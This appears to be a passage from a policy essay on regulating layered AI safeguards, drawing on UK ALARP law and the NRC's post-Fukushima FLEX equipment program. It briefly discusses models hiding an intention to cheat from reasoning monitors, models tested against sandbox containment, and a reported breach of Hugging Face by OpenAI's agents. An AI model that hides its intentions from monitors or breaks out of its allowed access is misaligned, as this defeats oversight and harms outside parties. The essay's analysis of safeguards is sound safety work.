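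The developer that bears only 0.2 units per successful attack left out a layer that cost 1 unit and prevented 6 units of total harm. Under the British duty, all 6 units would count, and the developer would have to add the layer even if it cost 12, whether or not the layer earned credit.

That calculation requires knowing how many more attacks the layer would stop. Suppose the developer knows only that its existing stack lets through 5 of 100 attacks and that the new layer misses 10% of attacks in general. The new layer might stop all 5 or none, so its benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 10 units. The comparison in HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires an estimate of the benefit, which can't be derived from separate miss rates. If the assessor applied the worst-case rule here too, the estimated benefit would be zero and the developer wouldn't have to add the layer.

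Placing the burden of proof on the developer can resolve this. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to show the gross disproportion. A developer that wants to leave out a layer would likewise have to show that the layer does too little for its cost, so uncertainty about overlap would count against leaving it out. The assessor could then be cautious in both decisions, assuming that the layer works well when deciding whether to require it and that it stops nothing new when deciding how much risk remains.

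The duty also requires less evidence than credit does. If the layer stops a share *s* of the 5 attacks that currently succeed, and each attack does 2 units of harm, its benefit is 10*s*. At a cost of 1, the developer must install it if *s* is at least 5% with a factor of 2, or at least 1% with a factor of 10.

A small test can show whether the developer must add a layer. Suppose the developer collects 20 harmful requests that have already got past the existing stack, and the new layer stops 4 of them. The assessor can be 95% confident that *s* is above 7%, so the developer must add the layer at either factor. Finding those 20 requests takes about 400 attempts if the existing stack misses 5%. The test provides little evidence about whether the whole stack meets a pass mark of 0.01, but it shows that the layer is worth having. A developer that suspects the new layer duplicates existing ones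 can use the same method. If the layer stops none of 59 such requests, *s* is probably below 5%, and at a factor of 2 the developer may leave it out.

### Portable equipment at nuclear plants

The United States has tried something close to a mandate without credit. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to prepare for a long loss of power and of their normal means of removing heat. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) describes the industry's response, a set of "diverse and flexible" strategies known as FLEX. Plants bought portable generators and pumps that staff could move into place and connect. The orders covered every US plant, so an owner couldn't avoid the cost by keeping its old equipment, as owners could under the policy on digital channels.

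Operators then asked for credit anyway. According to EPRI, plants often didn't have to include these strategies in their risk models, but many saw an advantage in doing so. Linthicum and Powell explain in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* that a lower calculated risk gives a plant more margin in regulatory decisions, such as how long it has to restore failed equipment.

An industry white paper proposed simple values for these calculations. It put the chance that plant staff would fail to deploy the equipment at 0.1, and the chance that the equipment would fail at 0.1 for each available set. With a spare set, the equipment figure fell to 0.01, which is what two sets would give if they failed independently. NRC staff wrote in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) that the human error value was "not supported by any analyses or data". They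 also found the equipment values unjustified and noted that the paper did not seem to consider common-cause failure.

The staff raised a second kind of dependence. The white paper treated bad working conditions as random, so they would rarely coincide with an emergency. The staff replied that this might hold for faults inside the plant but not for external events. A flood that cuts off the power can also stop workers from moving a pump.

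The NRC staff thought a single cautious value might be enough for limited purposes, such as judging how serious a past event was. But for a change to a plant's licence, they wanted a full analysis of the human actions and how those actions depended on each other.

Better figures took years to produce. In 2017, Presley's *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA* described the industry's data on failure rates as "extremely limited". Two national support centres accounted for most of the reported failures, and plants seemed to be under-reporting successful tests. An owners' group took over the work that year and had a draft ready for the NRC to audit in March 2020.

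The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) lists the draft's weaknesses. The draft did not define a failure, so reviewers could disagree about whether a generator had failed if it started only with the help of battery charging cables. Plants might have counted one start twice if it satisfied both a monthly and an annual test. Some engines had probably run without a load, which can hide faults. The method relied heavily on engineering judgement where data were scarce. The draft also had no analysis of common-cause failure. The auditors still thought a version that dealt with their concerns would provide a robust basis for failure probabilities.

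The draft already showed that most of the portable equipment was less reliable than similar permanently installed equipment. Montecalvo (2020) reports in *NRC’s audit results for the PWROG’s FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* that portable diesel generators failed to start about three times as often and failed while running about five times as often.

Linthicum and Powell later published estimates based on 99 plants. A portable diesel generator had a 4.35% chance of failing to start and, once running, a 24.7% chance of failing within 24 hours. It therefore had about a 28% chance of not completing a 24-hour run, nearly three times the white paper's 0.1.

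| Failure probability | One generator | Two generators, if independent | Two generators, if failures are nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper's value | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Later estimate, 24-hour run | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The later estimate may be too high. Linthicum and Powell warn that the running figure depends on a few failures in very little running time, because plants rarely ran the equipment for more than an hour. They hoped the rates would fall as plants fixed early problems and collected more data. But an assessor who had accepted 0.01 in 2015 would have had no data to support it, and the first industry-wide estimates were much worse.

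The NRC gave some credit in the meantime. "Credit for FLEX has been provided", Montecalvo told an industry meeting in September 2020. In June 2022, ten years after the order, the NRC was still meeting industry representatives to discuss the data behind that credit. That month Anderson (2022), writing for the NEI in *Industry Comments on Draft Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project Report*, argued that the NRC's study of one plant showed FLEX substantially reducing risk, and that its benefits "must be considered in regulatory decisions". The NRC had cautioned that using a method in the study did not mean endorsing it for regulation. By then the dispute was mostly about how much credit to give and on what evidence.

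### Equipment that nobody practises with

The order put the equipment on site but was less successful at ensuring people could use it. In 2018 the NRC asked six experts, three from its own staff and three from industry, how likely workers were to make mistakes with it. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) reports that the panel gave high error probabilities compared with most control-room actions, partly because the scenarios were deliberately difficult. The experts were also concerned about long-term maintenance and about training, which had no well-defined intervals and might not include hands-on practice.

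The panel thought that using the equipment in more ordinary emergencies would make workers more familiar with it and help confirm that it was in good condition. Those are the uses for which many plants were seeking credit. This is some evidence that credit encourages effort that a mandate alone does not, but the panel was small, and half its members came from an industry that wanted the credit. Xing and colleagues also found that workers' actions had become more reliable by 2019 because plants had improved their programmes. The desire for credit could have contributed to those improvements, but so could the NRC's attention.

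There is firmer evidence that seeking credit produced information. According to Presley, EPRI set up its database to improve maintenance and later expanded it to estimate reliability. Operators needed failure rates for their risk models, and when they collected them, they found that the equipment failed more often than expected. A plant that was only required to own a generator would have had less reason to measure how often it failed.

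The experts also argued for requiring equipment regardless of credit. They thought having FLEX available made plants safer, whether or not it lowered the calculated risk of core damage, because it gave staff more ways to respond to an extreme event.

### AI codes and company frameworks

AI developers face much looser requirements than the 2012 order. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to appropriate safeguards that can withstand attack. Examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse some requests, and releasing it in stages. Each company chooses its own combination, but it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well its safeguards work. That margin could cover unknown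 overlap between layers, but the company decides how large it is.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them "to acceptable levels", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of three companies. The policy set this outcome without prescribing layers or a way to credit them, so Anthropic had to justify both in its argument for any particular stack. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one built around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

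Google DeepMind's plan, as the same comparison quotes it, requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Those bodies could apply the worst-case rule, assume independence or rely on their own judgement, and still meet this requirement.

OpenAI has committed itself more explicitly to layers. Its undated *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking safeguards "to create safety through redundancy". Redundancy alone would allow duplicates, but the company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four more varied layers of protection. OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from training to public use. During training, when the company is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, restricted environments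 that limit what the model can reach. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important later.

Relying less on an uncertain layer is an informal way of crediting it. OpenAI judges whether "the combined protections are sufficient" at each stage, and its internal safety group may review the decision. Assessing the layers together is right, but some of them could fail together. OpenAI's monitors check a model's reasoning and actions for unsafe behaviour, and they work better when the model writes down an intention to cheat. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would weaken both alignment and monitoring.

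OpenAI does test part of the stack as a unit. It confines models using sandboxes, separate virtual machines and barriers that cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet, then has teams of its strongest models try to get through them. This comes closer to showing how well the barriers work together than testing each one alone, although another attacker might find a route that OpenAI's models overlook.

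In September, OpenAI proposed more formal requirements for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

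Each heading in those guidelines calls for a different kind of safeguard, so a developer couldn't satisfy them with three copies of one classifier. Requiring some variety of mechanism makes diversity more likely but doesn't demonstrate it. A safety case would also be a natural place to present joint tests. For now the guidelines are OpenAI's own proposals, and OpenAI expects them to change.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" for managing its most serious risks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A damaging public failure seems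 to have prompted this layer, which fits the earlier point that developers add safeguards when they bear enough of the harm themselves, though OpenAI added it only after the breach.

### Cheap compliance

A legal mandate would bind a developer that bears little of the harm, but that developer would also have the most reason to comply cheaply. Suppose the law requires a fourth layer, and the developer can build either a thorough version or a minimal one. As before, 5 of 100 attacks currently succeed, and each does 2 units of harm in total.

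| Version | Cost | Successful attacks prevented | Total harm prevented | Net cost if the developer bears 0.2 per success | Net gain if it bears 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Minimal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The developer that bears 0.5 builds the thorough version, but it would have done so without the mandate. The one that bears 0.2 builds the minimal version, so the mandate prevents 1 unit of harm when the thorough version would have prevented 6. To change that developer's choice, credit for the thorough version would have to be worth at least 0.3 more than credit for the minimal one. The worst-case rule would not provide that difference unless the thorough version became the best layer in the stack.

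An ALARP duty would be better than a simple instruction to install a layer, because it would also cover the upgrade. The thorough version costs 0.8 more and prevents another 5 units of harm, so the duty would require the developer to build it. But an inspector would have to tell the two versions apart, and a list of installed safeguards would show a fourth layer in either case.

A developer could also meet a mandate that only counts layers by adding the copied classifier that exposed the weakness of partial credit rules. Specifying the kinds of layer would prevent only the most obvious copies. The regulator could instead require each new layer to stop a minimum share of what gets past the others, and check this with a test like the one on 20 requests. The developer would then need some joint evidence, though much less than it would need to earn credit.

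### How many layers are enough

An ALARP duty has a natural stopping point if the assessor knows what each layer does. Suppose the attacks that currently succeed do 10 units of harm, and each further layer costs 1 unit and prevents 80% of the remaining harm. The first layer prevents 8 units, the second 1.6, the third 0.32 and the fourth 0.064. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer must add the first two layers. With a factor of 10, it must also add the third, but not the fourth.

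An assessor with no joint evidence never reaches a stopping point if it makes the opposite cautious assumptions described earlier. It gives the layers already added no credit, so it still counts 10 units of harm after every addition. It also assumes that the next layer will work well, so that layer always seems worth adding. The developer would have to keep adding layers indefinitely, and each could add delay and false refusals. These assumptions work for deciding on one layer, but an assessor that applies them repeatedly needs either joint tests or a limit set in some other way.

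HSE usually avoids the calculation by starting from established good practice. For many decisions it doesn't expect a detailed analysis, and a firm can't use such an analysis to undermine an existing standard. An AI regulator could require the layers that careful developers already use, and ask for a calculation only when a developer wanted to do something different.

This would be simple to enforce, but HSE also recognises that good practice may be missing or out of date, and AI safeguards change quickly. If most developers build their classifiers on the same few base models, requiring everyone to copy them would also spread a common-cause failure across the industry.

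A mandate also doesn't help a developer that the worst-case rule keeps off the market, because the developer must pay for the required layer and still can't deploy. A mandate is more useful for products already in use, where people are exposed to the risk while the developer decides whether another layer is worth the money.
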